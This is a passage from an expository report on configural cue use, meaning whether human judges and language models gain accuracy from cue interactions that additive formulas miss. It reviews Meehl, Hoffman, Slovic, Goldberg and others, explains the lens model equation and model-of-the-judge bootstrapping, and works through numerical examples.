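# Configural cue use: whether language models gain accuracy from cue interactions that linear models miss

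## What configural cue use means

Configural cue use means letting the meaning of one piece of information depend on the others when making a judgment. The idea comes from clinical psychology, where practitioners in the 1940s and 1950s held that they read a patient's record as a whole and that a formula that only added up test scores would miss what they saw in it. Psychologists have been testing that claim on human judges ever since. The same question now arises for language models, which read a case as ordinary prose and judge it by a rule that nobody wrote down.

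The American psychologist Paul Meehl stated the clinicians' claim and spent much of his career checking it. In *Wanted—A Good Cookbook*, Meehl (1956) describes how a clinician would explain getting from a set of test profiles to a description of the patient. The clinician would say he combines what each test dimension means, his memories of earlier patients with similar profile patterns, and what he knows of the research. Meehl agreed that clinicians work this way, but he doubted whether "that rusty digital computer in our heads" was the most efficient instrument for the job. Two years earlier, in *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, he had suggested that skill with patterns might be one reason a clinician would do better than a mechanical rule. *The Utilization of Configural Indicators in Decision Making*, by Edgell, Harbison and colleagues, traces the research on configural judgment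 back to that suggestion.

Testing whether a clinician does better than a rule requires a definition of "better." In Meehl's version of the test, as Recht (2025) reconstructs it in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*, the question has a short list of possible answers (the parolee reoffends or does not), the clinician and the rule receive the same information, and whichever does better on average over many cases wins.

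### Cues, criteria and formulas

A cue is a piece of information about a case that a judge or a formula can use, such as a test score or a remark in an essay. The criterion is the outcome or true state that the judge is trying to predict. An additive model, also called a linear model, multiplies each cue by a fixed weight and sums the results. Hoffman (1960), in *The Paramorphic Representation of Clinical Judgment*, proposed it as a description of the clinician. With J for the judgment, X for the cues and A for the weights, it reads:

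J = A₁X₁ + A₂X₂ + … + AₖXₖ

In this formula a ten-point rise in one test score moves the judgment by the same amount for every patient, whatever the rest of the record looks like. An interaction is a case in which that fails, so that the effect of one cue depends on the value of another. The usual way to write one is to add a product:

J = A₁X₁ + A₂X₂ + A₁₂X₁X₂

If X₁ goes up by one point, the judgment now changes by A₁ + A₁₂X₂, so the effect of the first cue depends on the value of the second. Configural cue use means that a judge's judgments contain interactions like this. Hoffman's own interaction model contains only the products, but analysts today normally include the single cues as well.

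This definition concerns judgments, not the experience of judging. Hoffman stated that by "mental process" he meant only a functional relationship between the information that goes in and the judgment that comes out. A clinician may experience a profile as a single picture even though her ratings follow a weighted sum. Studies from the 1960s on found that weighted sums reproduce most of such judges' decisions.

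The distinction between configural and additive is separate from the one between human and statistical, because a statistical method can be configural. Recht describes the textbook argument for statistical prediction, which starts by grouping people whose recorded data are identical, then finds how often the outcome occurred in each group and predicts accordingly. A table of these rates has a row for every pattern of cues, so it includes every interaction between them. But the table grows quickly. Ten yes-or-no cues give 1,024 rows and twenty give more than a million, most of them empty in any real set of records, whereas an additive formula for twenty cues needs only twenty weights and a constant.

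### Two worked examples

Meehl published the limiting case in 1950, using a questionnaire with two true-false items. In each of two groups, half the people answer "true" to each item, so neither answer alone helps identify a person's group. But everyone in one group gives the same answer to both items, and everyone in the other group gives two different answers.

For example, suppose 100 patients and 100 healthy people each answer two true-false items. Fifty patients answer true-true and fifty false-false, while fifty healthy people answer true-false and fifty false-true. If "true" is coded as +1 and "false" as −1, the product of the two answers is +1 for every patient and −1 for every healthy person, so it identifies everyone correctly. Each item has a correlation of zero with group membership, and so does any weighted sum of the two. But a sum can still help classify people. Counting the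 "true" answers and labeling anyone with two of them a patient catches fifty patients, raises no false alarms, and classifies 150 of the 200 people correctly. The same sum has a correlation of zero and an accuracy of 75%, so it matters a good deal which score a study reports.

Edgell and colleagues use a milder and more realistic case. A physician uses two independent test results, cue 1 and cue 2, to decide which of two equally common strains of flu a patient has. When cue 2 has its first value, one reading of cue 1 means a 90% chance of flu 1 and the other means a 10% chance. When cue 2 has its second value, the chance of flu 1 is 50% whatever cue 1 shows. For a physician who ignores cue 2, cue 1 is right 70% of the time, the average of 90% and 50%. Cue 2 is useless on its own, since flu 1 has a 50% chance at either value, and helps only by indicating how reliable cue 1 is.

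Edgell and colleagues then add a third cue that acts as a switch. At one value of cue 3, cue 1 is 90% accurate and cue 2 is irrelevant; at the other value, their roles are reversed. They call this a configural indicator and think it is the more natural arrangement, because physicians often use one symptom to decide which further test is worth running.

### Curves, and interactions that come and go with the scale

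A cue can have a nonlinear effect without interacting with another cue. Hoffman noted that clinicians seldom believe effects are linear: an extreme score may count for more than its distance from the middle would suggest, and beyond some point a higher score may add nothing. He classed models with such nonlinear effects as configurational too. This report separates these effects from interactions because each involves only one cue. For example, concern about a patient might climb steeply once an anxiety score passes some threshold. If it climbs by the same amount for patients with low and high depression scores, the two cues do not interact.

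Interactions between cues are easy to confuse with curved effects of single cues. When two cues rise and fall together, their product is nearly the same as the square of either one, so an analyst who fits products but leaves out squares may report an interaction when the effect is only curved.

A second complication is that some interactions appear on one scale of measurement but not on another. In the table below, a judge rates risk from two cues, A and B, each either low or high. The right-hand columns show the same ratings as base-2 logarithms. Taking logarithms preserves the order of the ratings but changes the relative sizes of the gaps between them.

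| Ratings | Cue B | A low | A high | Effect of A | A low (log) | A high (log) | Effect of A (log) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First judge | low | 1 | 2 | +1 | 0 | 1 | +1 |
| First judge | high | 4 | 8 | +4 | 2 | 3 | +1 |
| Second judge | low | 2 | 8 | +6 | 1 | 3 | +2 |
| Second judge | high | 4 | 1 | −3 | 2 | 0 | −2 |

For the first judge, cue A seems to matter four times as much when B is high, but on the log scale A adds one point whether B is high or low. For the second judge, A raises the rating when B is low and lowers it when B is high. This is a crossover interaction, and no change of scale that keeps the ratings in order can remove it, because such a change cannot turn a decrease into an increase. In a two-by-two table, if each cue moves the rating in the same direction at both values of the other, some order-preserving change of scale will make the table additive.

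Both worked examples are crossovers. This is obvious in Meehl's example, but in the flu example the crossover appears only in the effect of cue 2. The first value of cue 2 raises the chance of flu 1 from 50% to 90% when cue 1 has one value and lowers it from 50% to 10% when cue 1 has the other.

This matters in practice because many judgments are probabilities. Logistic regression, the standard additive method for yes-or-no outcomes, adds cue weights on the log-odds scale. If the odds start even and each of two cues multiplies them by nine, the first cue alone raises the probability from 50% to 90%. When the second cue is already present, the first raises it only from 90% to just under 99%. This looks like a strong interaction in probabilities, even though the formula contains no product of the two cues. An interaction that disappears when the scale changes reflects the choice of scale and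 may show nothing about how the judge combines cues.

### Use, presence and gain

Research on pattern judgment addresses three questions: whether the judge uses interactions between cues, whether the outcome depends on them, and whether using them improves prediction. Many arguments go wrong by answering one of these questions with evidence about another. Evidence on the first comes from the judgments alone, without knowing how any case turned out. The second is about the world and can be answered without a judge. The third requires both judgments and outcomes, from cases not used to build the rule, because a formula with enough products of cues can fit almost any set of past cases.

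A judge can use an interaction between cues that doesn't help predict the outcome. If the outcome is a weighted sum of two cues, a clinician who treats high values on both as especially meaningful adds error to her judgments. A judge can also use a real interaction but get its direction wrong.

Edgell and colleagues directly measured the reverse case, in which interactions are present but judges underuse them. They trained 181 psychology students on the flu task for 400 trials, giving the right answer after each, and then expressed the students' responses and the true probabilities on the same scale. On this scale, a cue that is right 70% of the time has a validity of 0.2. Every interaction in the experiment also had a validity of 0.2, but the students' use of them varied. With the switch cue, the students' average weights were 0.16 for each of the two informative cues and 0.11 for each interaction.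 In the simpler arrangement, where the third cue altered the validity of only one other cue, the weight on the interaction was 0.04 or 0.07, depending on which cue was altered.

The presence of an interaction between cues does not guarantee a gain in accuracy either, as the flu example shows. The figures in the next table follow from the probabilities that Edgell and colleagues assigned. "Additive" is the highest accuracy that any weighted sum of the cues can reach, and "pattern" is the highest accuracy possible with full knowledge of the interactions.

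| Arrangement | Rule | Diagnoses right | Variance in outcome explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| One cue alters the worth of another | Additive | 70% | 16% |
| One cue alters the worth of another | Pattern | 70% | 32% |
| Switch cue | Additive | 80% | 32% |
| Switch cue | Pattern | 90% | 64% |

In the first arrangement, knowing the interaction doubles the variance explained but does not improve diagnostic accuracy on average. A physician who understands the interaction can tell when she is 90% sure and when she is guessing, but her best guess is still the diagnosis cue 1 indicates. With the switch cue, the interactions add ten percentage points of accuracy. The additive rule reaches 80% by giving two points for cue 1 and one each for cues 2 and 3, and diagnosing flu 1 at three points or more. It gives the better answer for seven of the eight possible patterns. The students made more use of the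 interactions with the switch cue. Edgell and colleagues attribute this to the naturalness of that arrangement, but part of the reason may be that ignoring the interaction in the first arrangement did not reduce accuracy.

A gain can also be small because the cue is rare. Recht retells Meehl's story of Professor Glotz, who goes to the cinema on 90% of Fridays but has a broken leg this Friday. The broken leg overrides all the other evidence, so any sensible person would use it, and a formula that omits it will get that evening wrong. But if Glotz has a broken leg on one Friday in a hundred, the person who notices it gains only about one percentage point in accuracy over the formula. Meehl held that a clinician's insight may be real, but that its value still has to show up in average accuracy.

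A judge may also beat an additive formula without using any interaction between cues. She may have a cue that the formula lacks, or read the same cue more accurately, and still combine her cues by adding them.

### What a language model is, and three ways to get a judgment from one

Hoffman's method required someone to first reduce each patient to a fixed set of numbers or categories. Recht remarks that more and more kinds of information are machine-readable, and that language models can now process detailed patient records. They can also process personal narratives, which are texts or interviews in which people describe their own lives, past or imagined.

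A language model is a neural network, a very large formula with millions or billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Given a stretch of text, it gives a probability for each word or word fragment that could come next. Developers set the weights by training the network on enormous quantities of text, and then usually train it further so that its continuations work as answers to requests. Between input and output, the network represents each fragment of text as a long list of numbers, called an internal state, and recomputes that list in each layer using the surrounding text. This computation is far from additive, so a language model can in principle represent interactions between cues. Experiments are needed to determine whether its judgments of a given kind of case contain any.

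The simplest way to get a judgment is to prompt the model with the story and a question about the story's author, which leaves the model's weights unchanged. The judgment is zero-shot if the prompt contains no labelled examples and the model was not previously trained on the task. Comparing a zero-shot judgment with a regression formula is lopsided, because the formula was fitted to cases with known outcomes and the model has been given none for this task.

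Fine-tuning removes that handicap. The researcher trains the model further on stories with known outcomes, which changes its weights, so the model can learn whatever in those stories correlates with the outcome, including interactions between cues.

In the third method, the researcher leaves the weights alone, runs each story through the network, and copies out the internal states. The researcher then fits a linear classifier to them, which is an additive formula that sorts cases into classes using the numbers in those states as cues. The name "linear" can mislead, because the formula is additive in the internal states, but the network may have already combined the cues in the story to produce those states. If one of the numbers already represents "the two answers agree", a single weight on that number solves Meehl's two-item problem.

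## Whether human judges combine cues configurally

Psychologists could not directly observe how clinicians combine cues, so they had to infer it from the clinicians' ratings. Hoffman fitted an additive formula to one judge's ratings of many cases and measured how much of the variation it missed. Two of his judges each rated the intelligence of 100 people from nine cues, then rated the same people again several days later. The best weighted sum of the cues correlated 0.95 with the first judge's ratings and 0.83 with the second's. Judges are not perfectly consistent, and no formula can predict the inconsistent part of their ratings, so Hoffman used the repeat ratings to correct for it. After this correction, the weighted sum accounted for essentially all the stable variation in the first judge's ratings but left about 18% of the variance in the second judge's unexplained.

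That 18% could come from configural cue use, but it could also come from curved effects of single cues. The two are hard to tell apart in real records, where cues are correlated, so Hoffman and his colleagues began constructing their own cases.

### Crossing the cues

Hoffman, Paul Slovic and Leonard Rorer, all of the Oregon Research Institute, introduced the new method in a 1968 study of radiologists. *Analyzing the Expert Judge* (Slovic, 1968) explains the method and applies it to stockbrokers. The researcher chooses the cues, gives each a few possible values, such as "up" and "down", and builds cases covering every combination. Each value of a cue appears equally often with each value of every other cue, so the cues are uncorrelated. If each cue has only two values, its individual effect cannot be curved either. The judge rates all the cases, and the researcher runs an analysis of variance,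 which divides the variation in the ratings into main effects of single cues and interactions between them. A cue's main effect is the change in the average rating, across all combinations of the other cues, when that cue moves from one value to the other.

One of Slovic's brokers, Broker A, rated made-up companies on a nine-point scale, from a strong recommendation not to buy to a strong recommendation to buy. The table gives his average ratings, calculated from the effects Slovic reports, by dividend yield and profit margin trend.

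| Profit margin trend | Low yield | High yield | Effect of high yield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Down | 5.19 | 5.69 | +0.50 |
| Up | 5.94 | 5.66 | −0.28 |

Broker A preferred a high yield when margins were falling and a low one when they were rising. Averaged over the two rows, a high yield raised his rating by 0.11 points, which could easily be chance, so an analyst who looked only at main effects would conclude that he ignored yield. The interaction is half the difference between yield's effects in the two rows, or 0.39 points. Because it is a crossover, no change of scale would remove it.

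Analysts usually compare effects by their share of the total variance, which depends on the square of each effect's size. Much of the disagreement over whether experts are configural comes from this squaring. For example, Broker A's strongest cue, the company's near-term prospects, moved his average rating by 2.17 points, about five and a half times as much as the interaction between yield and margin. But it accounted for 33% of the variance in his ratings, and the interaction for only 1%.

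### Radiologists and stockbrokers

The radiologists in the 1968 study used signs visible on X-rays to judge whether gastric ulcers were malignant. According to Slovic, they interpreted the signs configurally in many cases, but doing so made little difference overall. A linear combination of the signs predicted most of the variation in their diagnoses.

Slovic studied the stock market partly because analysts there insist that they read patterns. Many claim, for example, that a recent price change can't be interpreted without knowing the trading volume. He asked Broker A for the smallest number of facts on which he could comfortably base a recommendation. The broker named 11, all standard items in Standard & Poor's reports, such as the price/earnings ratio and the trends in yearly earnings and trading volume. Covering every combination of 11 two-valued facts would take 2,048 companies. Slovic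 used a balanced sixteenth of them, 128 companies, which is enough to estimate the main effects and pairwise interactions as long as interactions among many cues are negligible. Broker A spent ten and a half hours on his ratings. He had recruited Broker B as someone with a similar approach to picking stocks, but the two men's ratings correlated only 0.32.

Six main effects accounted for about 72% of the variance in Broker A's ratings, and six interactions for another 7%. For Broker B, seven main effects accounted for 80% and five interactions for 5%. Slovic called these shares comparable to the radiologists' and conceded that they could suggest configural use is negligible. He preferred to add up the effects in rating points, without squaring them. On that measure, interactions made up 27% of the total for Broker A and 19% for Broker B, and he concluded that both men processed cues configurally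 to a substantial degree.

The variance shares and the rating points both describe the same ratings correctly. The shares indicate how well a linear formula would reproduce a broker's recommendations, and the points indicate how far a combination of facts could move a recommendation. Slovic's third way of counting is harder to defend. He suggested that once two cues interact, their main effects should count as configural too, which raises the shares to 36% for Broker A and 85% for Broker B. Broker B's figure is high because his interactions happened to involve his strongest cues. For instance, the price/earnings ratio moved his average rating by 1.68 points and took part in two interactions of 0.30 and 0.55 points, and this rule counts all 1.68 points as configural.

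Some of the ten statistically significant interactions Slovic found could be due to chance. Eleven cues make 55 pairs, so he tested 110 pairs across the two brokers, and at the usual 5% threshold chance alone would produce five or six. The overlap between the brokers is better evidence that they combined cues. Both men combined trading volume with the trend in a stock's recent high prices, and with the trend in its recent lows, and each of these interactions had almost the same form in both men. If chance had picked five pairs for each broker, the probability of two or more in common would be about 6%, before considering whether their forms matched. So the brokers probably did use some patterns, and shared a few of them.

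### How judges describe their own weighting

Slovic showed Broker A graphs of three of his interactions and asked him to explain them. The broker said that falling margins probably mean falling earnings, and a high dividend compensates for that. When margins are rising, he said, a good company doesn't usually pay a large dividend, so a high yield suggests that it is investing too little in growth. He also said that a stock rising on heavy volume has many buyers, while one falling on heavy volume has everyone selling.

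The broker's explanations are sensible, and all three interactions were crossovers. But he gave these explanations after seeing the graphs, so they are weak evidence of how he reasoned while rating. His earlier account, from when he chose the 11 facts, is better supported than Slovic suggested. He had an elaborate rationale for each fact, and Slovic thought it notable that several had no significant influence on his ratings. Five facts had no significant main effect, but four of them appear in his significant interactions. Only the number of shares outstanding had no detectable influence.

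Hoffman got a judge's own view more simply, by asking the judge to divide 100 points among the cues according to their importance. Slovic had both brokers do this after they finished rating. Broker A's points very closely matched each cue's importance measured in rating points, including interactions. Broker B's matched less closely. Neither man's points resembled the variance shares, which exaggerate the gap between the strongest cues and the rest. Slovic took this as a reason to prefer rating points, but his argument assumes that experts have some insight into their own weighting, which his study was meant to test.

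Hoffman's own results suggest that judges' insight into their own weights is unrelated to how linear their judgments are, or at least that either can occur without the other. A weighted sum reproduced one judge's ratings almost perfectly, yet he misjudged his weights, most of all for three of the nine cues. The sum left 18% of the variance in the other judge's ratings unexplained, but the points that judge assigned agreed closely with the fitted weights.

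Another of Hoffman's examples is a counselling psychologist who rated people's sociability from eight scales of a personality questionnaire. He said that he looked for an overall pattern. For instance, he let one pair of scales affect his rating only if both scores were quite high or quite low. Hoffman wrote a formula to match this description, with products for two pairs of scales and extra emphasis on extreme scores. It correlated 0.88 with the psychologist's ratings, while a weighted sum of the eight scales correlated 0.91. The psychologist had also overstated the importance of both products. Hoffman wondered whether people like to think of themselves as more complex than they are, though he admitted that this was a reckless generalization from a sample of one. But Rorer, in *A Circuitous Route to Bootstrapping Selection Procedures*, reviewed ten years of such research and found that in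 most cases a linear model predicts a judge's decisions more accurately than the judge can.

### Clinicians reading personality profiles

The best-known test of the clinicians' own claim uses material that Meehl collected in the mid-1950s. The Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory (MMPI) is a long true-false questionnaire that gives a profile of scores on separate scales. Meehl gathered the profiles of 861 psychiatric patients from seven hospitals and clinics, all clearly diagnosed as either psychotic or neurotic, and had 29 clinical psychologists judge from the profile alone which diagnosis each patient had. They rated each profile on an 11-step scale from least to most psychotic and had to place a fixed number of profiles at each step. Goldberg (1970) recounts in *Man versus Model of Man* that Meehl chose this task because people who worked with the MMPI considered the difference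 between the two kinds of profile "highly configural".

These were real patients with correlated scores, so an analyst could not cross the cues and had to fit formulas to the ratings instead. Goldberg fitted a weighted sum of 11 scale scores to each psychologist's ratings. Across all 861 profiles, its correlation with the ratings averaged 0.77, or about 59% of the variance. He then did the same for a composite judge, the average of all 29 psychologists' ratings, and the correlation rose to 0.89, or 79% of the variance. Averaging cancels random error and dilutes any pattern rule that only one or two psychologists used, so much of what the formulas missed in individual psychologists was either random error or rules that few of them shared.

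Even the 0.89 probably understates how linear the composite judge was. The psychologists spread their ratings over the scale separately within each of the seven samples, so the same profile could get different ratings in different samples. A single formula for all 861 patients can't reproduce those differences. When Goldberg fitted a separate formula in each sample, the correlations with the composite ratings ran from 0.89 to 0.96.

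A little of what the formulas missed was systematic. In six of the seven samples, the part of the psychologists' ratings that the formulas missed had a positive average correlation with the part of the true diagnoses that a linear formula missed. Across all patients, this correlation was only 0.08 for the typical psychologist and 0.13 for the composite, but random error does not tend to correlate with the diagnosis. Goldberg, citing a 1968 study by Wiggins and Hoffman, took this as a sign that nonlinear judgment contributed at least slightly to the psychologists' accuracy. That contribution could come from curved effects of single scales as easily as from interactions.

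### Whether a good linear fit means a linear judge

Hoffman warned from the start against reading the formula as a description of thought. He called his formulas "paramorphic" representations because they reproduce the judge's judgments but may be nothing like the way the judge reaches them. The word comes from mineralogy, where calcite that has formed from aragonite is called a paramorph of it, since the two minerals have the same chemical composition but different crystal structures. Hoffman also gave an example from algebra. For positive numbers, X + Y always equals the square root of X² + Y² + 2XY, so no set of judgments could show which formula a judge was using, even though the second contains a product and two squares. Goldberg raised the same doubt in the title of a 1968 review, which asked whether the research had found simple processes or only simple models. He later called it "probably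 somewhat inappropriate" to explain clinicians' reasoning with regression formulas.

Rorer tested this doubt by programming a computer to rate imaginary medical school applicants from three cues by rules he knew, then analyzing the ratings as if they had come from a person. One rule was purely configural: it gave two of the cues values from 0 to 3 and multiplied them. In the analysis of variance, main effects accounted for 78% of the variance and the interaction for 22%, and a weighted sum correlated 0.88 with the ratings. These ratings contained no error. Rorer thought that in realistic data most such interactions would no longer be statistically significant, and a researcher would conclude that the judge was adding the cues.

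The method does better when one cue changes what another means. In one of Rorer's rules, the first cue determined which of the other two to use, and interactions accounted for 43% of the variance. The two hypothetical risk judges from the previous section differ in the same way. In an analysis of variance, the interaction would account for only 8% of the variance for the first judge, whose ratings always rise with cue A, and 70% for the second, for whom cue B reverses the meaning of A.

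So the small interaction shares that Slovic found, 5% and 7%, are roughly what a judge would produce by multiplying cues, but they rule out large and frequent reversals. Rorer doubted that such reversals are common. An admissions officer may forgive a low grade average in an applicant from a poor neighbourhood, but hardly anyone would prefer the lower of two averages. In more than ten years of looking, Rorer's institute had found good examples only among stock market indicators, in the judgments of Slovic's brokers, and even those reversals each amounted to less than half a point on a nine-point scale.

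### Other ways of not adding

A judge can depart from a weighted sum in ways that a few products capture badly. Under a conjunctive rule, a case rates highly only if it is adequate on every cue, so no strength makes up for a serious weakness. In 1970 the psychologist Hillel Einhorn proposed a formula that approximates this rule by raising each cue to a power and multiplying the results:

J = X₁ᵃ × X₂ᵇ × …

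Taking logarithms of both sides of Einhorn's conjunctive formula gives log J = a log X₁ + b log X₂ + …, which an analyst can fit by ordinary regression. A companion formula approximates the opposite, disjunctive rule, under which one outstanding cue is enough. *On detecting nonlinear noncompensatory judgment strategies* (Ganzach and Czaczkes, 1995) describes these two formulas as the usual way to detect such strategies. But because the conjunctive formula is additive on a logarithmic scale, it could fit better than a weighted sum simply because the judge uses the rating scale unevenly. A better fit has also been rare. Rorer's review covers models with logarithms, powers, products and branching rules. With a few exceptions, which he did not find exciting, the weighted sum predicted judges' decisions about as well as any of them.

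Ganzach and Czaczkes tested an alternative, the scatter model, which adds to a weighted sum a term for how widely the scores in a profile are spread. Suppose one patient scores 60 on two scales and another scores 40 and 80. The totals are equal, but the second profile has more scatter. If scatter raises the rating, the high score counts more than the low one, as under a disjunctive rule. If scatter lowers the rating, the low score counts more, as under a conjunctive rule. The simplest scatter model needs only one extra weight, while a formula with a separate product for every pair of the 11 MMPI scales needs 55, each of which a regression has to estimate from noisy ratings.

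Yoav Ganzach applied several versions of this model to Meehl's data in *Nonlinear models of clinical judgment* (1995). These versions fitted the psychologists' ratings better than the linear model did, and the departures from linearity were systematic and made psychological sense. He argued that earlier researchers had missed nonlinearity because they lacked good nonlinear models. Ganzach (2000) returned to the same ratings and suggested that clinicians look for confirmation of severe rather than mild pathology.

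This is good evidence that the psychologists were not simply adding scores, but it doesn't show how much they used interactions. With two cues, the scatter is ((X₁ − X₂)/2)², which equals (X₁² + X₂² − 2X₁X₂)/4. This contains two squares as well as a product, so a judge who gave extra weight to extreme scores on each scale separately could also show an effect of scatter. In a later article, also called *Nonlinear models of clinical judgment*, Ganzach proposed measuring only the nonlinearity that a community of judges shares, which separates it from individual quirks and noise.

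Crossed designs miss one kind of dependence altogether, because every case in them comes with the same set of cues. Birnbaum (1976) had people make intuitive predictions and found that a cue had less effect when more cues were available, and also when the other cue was more valid. Neither result fits an additive rule. Both fit an average in which each cue's weight is its share of the total:

J = (w₁X₁ + w₂X₂) / (w₁ + w₂)

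If a more trustworthy source supplies the second cue, w₂ goes up and the first cue counts for less. But as long as the sources stay the same, the formula is additive in X₁ and X₂. If a broker used this formula to judge Slovic's 128 companies, each described by the same 11 kinds of fact, an analysis of variance would find no interaction between cues in the broker's judgments.

The clearest evidence that people can use patterns comes from training them in a laboratory on a task that contains one, such as the flu task described earlier. The two test results are unrelated over all patients, but the task's probabilities imply that they correlate +0.44 among patients with one strain and −0.44 among patients with the other. No weighted sum of the two results can capture that difference. The students still learned part of it, and the weights they gave the interactions were between a fifth and just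 over half of the true values.

These students were novices. Edgell and colleagues describe the search for configural judges as fruitful in laboratory learning tasks but only a mixed success with real experts. This contrasts with the view, which Ganzach notes is often argued, that experts judge configurally and novices use simple linear strategies. Feedback may partly explain the difference. The students learned the right answer after every case, but Goldberg describes a working clinician, a psychologist at a suicide prevention centre, who only occasionally learns what happened to his callers.

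## Whether configural judgment made human predictions more accurate

Slovic's brokers and Meehl's psychologists used some patterns, even though a weighted sum reproduced most of their ratings. To find out whether the patterns helped, a researcher must divide a judge's accuracy into the part a weighted sum captures and the part it misses. Psychologists have done this since 1964 with a formula called the lens model equation.

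### The lens model equation

The lens model got its name because the psychologist Egon Brunswik described cues as a lens between a person and what they are trying to judge. Hammond, Hursch and Todd expressed this idea as a statistical formula in 1964, and Tucker gave the formula its present form the same year.

The analyst fits two additive formulas to the same cases and cues, one predicting the judge's ratings and the other predicting the outcomes (the criterion). Neither fits perfectly, so each rating and each outcome equals its formula's prediction plus a residual, the part the formula misses.

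Accuracy here means the correlation between the ratings and the criterion. If both are on a scale with a variance of 1, their correlation equals their covariance, and the covariance of two sums is the total of the covariances between their parts. There are four of these: the two predictions with each other, the two residuals with each other, and each prediction with the other formula's residual. Ordinary regression leaves residuals that have no correlation with any of the cues, and so none with any weighted sum of them. The two mixed covariances are therefore zero, which leaves:

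accuracy = G·Re·Rs + C·√(1−Re²)·√(1−Rs²)

- Re is the correlation between the criterion and the best weighted sum of the cues. It measures how well anyone could predict the outcome by adding.
- Rs is the correlation between the judge's ratings and the weighted sum that fits them best. The previous section reported this figure for brokers, psychologists and others as a measure of how linear they were.
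- G is the correlation between the two formulas' predictions. It is 1 if the judge weights the cues in the best proportions.
- C, or unmodelled agreement, is the correlation between the two residuals.

The equation has square roots because a covariance is a correlation multiplied by two standard deviations. A formula whose correlation with the ratings is Rs explains Rs² of their variance, so the residual has a standard deviation of √(1−Rs²).

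For example, suppose G is 0.9, Re is 0.6, Rs is 0.8 and C is 0.2. The first term is 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.432. The residuals have standard deviations of 0.8 for the criterion and 0.6 for the ratings, so the second term is 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.096. The judge's accuracy is their sum, 0.528, and a little under a fifth of it comes from something the additive formulas miss.

### What C can show

A positive C means that when the outcome is higher than the additive formula predicts, the judge's rating tends to be higher than her own formula predicts too. A judge who correctly uses an interaction between cues will produce this result, but so will one who correctly uses a curved effect of a single cue, because both formulas leave out the curve. So will a judge who uses a valid cue that the researcher didn't record. For example, if a doctor notices that a patient is pale and paleness wasn't recorded,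 its effect ends up in both residuals even if the doctor simply adds it to the other cues. Karelaia and Hogarth (2007) give both omitted cues and nonlinear use of cues as reasons why C may differ from zero in *Determinants of linear judgment*.

A C near zero is also ambiguous, because the judge may be using patterns that don't hold, and a C below zero can mean that she is applying a real pattern in the wrong direction. Chance limits C as well. If patterns could predict only a tenth of the variance in the criterion's residual and the rest were chance, even a judge who used those patterns perfectly would have a C of only about 0.32, the square root of 0.1. The whole second term is therefore a better guide than C to how much accuracy a judge gained from outside the additive formula.

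Even the second term can miss part of a judge's use of patterns. Rorer's program that multiplied two cues produced ratings that correlated 0.88 with a weighted sum. If a judge correctly multiplied cues this way, most of her skill would appear in the first term.

### A simple sum against clinicians and pattern rules

Meehl had predicted that no linear combination of MMPI scores would be able to separate psychotic from neurotic patients. Goldberg (1965), in *Diagnosticians vs. diagnostic signs*, tested the prediction with a very simple sum:

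L + Pa + Sc − Hy − Pt

This formula adds a patient's scores for defensive answering, paranoia and schizophrenia and subtracts the scores for hysteria and psychasthenia, an old term for obsessive worry. All five scores have equal weight. The table gives the sum's correlation with the actual diagnosis across Meehl's 861 patients. It also gives figures from Goldberg's 1970 article for the 29 psychologists and for linear formulas fitted to their ratings.

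| Source of the prediction | Correlation with diagnosis |
|---|---|
| Best weighted sum of all 11 scales, fitted to these patients | 0.46 |
| Five-scale sum | 0.44 |
| Most accurate formula fitted to a psychologist | 0.43 |
| Most accurate psychologist | 0.39 |
| Average of all 29 psychologists' ratings | 0.35 |
| Formula fitted to that average | 0.33 |
| Typical formula fitted to a psychologist | 0.31 |
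| Typical psychologist | 0.28 |

None of these predictions is very good. If the two groups were equal in size and their scores followed bell curves of equal width, a correlation of 0.44 would mean classifying about 69% of patients correctly, and 0.28 about 61%, compared with 50% by guessing.

The sum did better than the typical psychologist in six of the seven hospital and clinic samples. The best psychologist in a sample beat it in three of them, but the best psychologist differed from sample to sample, and picking the best of 29 after seeing the results overstates that psychologist's accuracy.

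This comparison isn't a clean test of pattern use, because researchers had derived the sum from patients whose diagnoses they knew, while the psychologists had only their training and experience. A fairer comparison is between the sum and configural formulas that had the same advantage. Goldberg examined many of these nonlinear rules in 1965, and none did as well as the sum.

*The Search for Configural Relationships in Personality Assessment* (1969) reports Goldberg's further trials of several methods, including regression with products of scales, typologies that sorted patients by the shape of their profiles, and the perceptron (an early neural network). He found a moderator variable, which changes how other scores relate to the diagnosis, but when he tested the methods on new cases, none improved on a simple linear function. In 1971 he checked whether any of 65 nonlinear rules that clinicians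 commonly used with the MMPI correlated with what a linear formula missed in the diagnoses. Only one correlated significantly, while about three would be expected to by chance.

### The model of the judge

A hospital can use a formula like the five-scale sum only if it has records of how earlier cases turned out. In a 1970 article, Goldberg asked whether a formula could improve on a judge when no such records exist. He fitted a linear formula to the judge's own ratings and then used the formula in the judge's place. Researchers call the formula a model of the judge and the method "bootstrapping", because it seems to improve the judge's predictions using her own ratings.

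The lens model equation gives the accuracy of such a model. Because the model's predictions are a weighted sum of the cues, Rs is 1, the second term disappears, and the accuracy is G·Re. In the worked example this is 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54, slightly higher than the judge's own 0.528, even though nearly a fifth of the judge's accuracy comes from the second term.

For 25 of Meehl's 29 psychologists, the model's predictions also correlated more closely with the diagnoses than the psychologist's own ratings did. The typical gain was small, from 0.28 to 0.31. No psychologist's model gained more than 0.07 or fell short by more than about 0.01.

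Goldberg tested these models on the same patients whose ratings he had used to fit them. He therefore also fitted each model to the ratings of some patients and compared its accuracy with the psychologist's on the rest. The models were more accurate in 86% of comparisons when fitted to half the patients, 79% when fitted to a seventh, and 72% when fitted to a tenth (86 patients). In the largest single sample, of 200 patients, all 29 models were more accurate than their psychologists when Goldberg used every case. When he fitted the 11 weights to 33 of those patients, the models were more accurate on the others 62% of the time.

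A linear model of a person's judgments can be more accurate than the person even when the outcome is configural. Goldberg describes an experiment by Yntema and Torgerson (1961) in which people learned to judge objects by size, shape and colour, with feedback. The experimenters had built interactions between the three cues into the correct answers. By the end of training, one person's judgments correlated 0.84 with the correct answers, and a linear model of those judgments correlated 0.89.

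### Why removing inconsistency can be worth more than the patterns

Subtracting the judge's accuracy from the model's gives:

model − judge = G·Re·(1−Rs) − C·√(1−Re²)·√(1−Rs²)

The first part is the accuracy the model gains by following the judge's weights exactly in every case. The second is the accuracy it loses by leaving out whatever the judge knew beyond the weighted sum. For the typical psychologist, G was 0.68, Re was 0.46, Rs was 0.77 and C was 0.08. The gain is about 0.07 and the loss about 0.05, so the model is more accurate than the judge by a little under 0.03.

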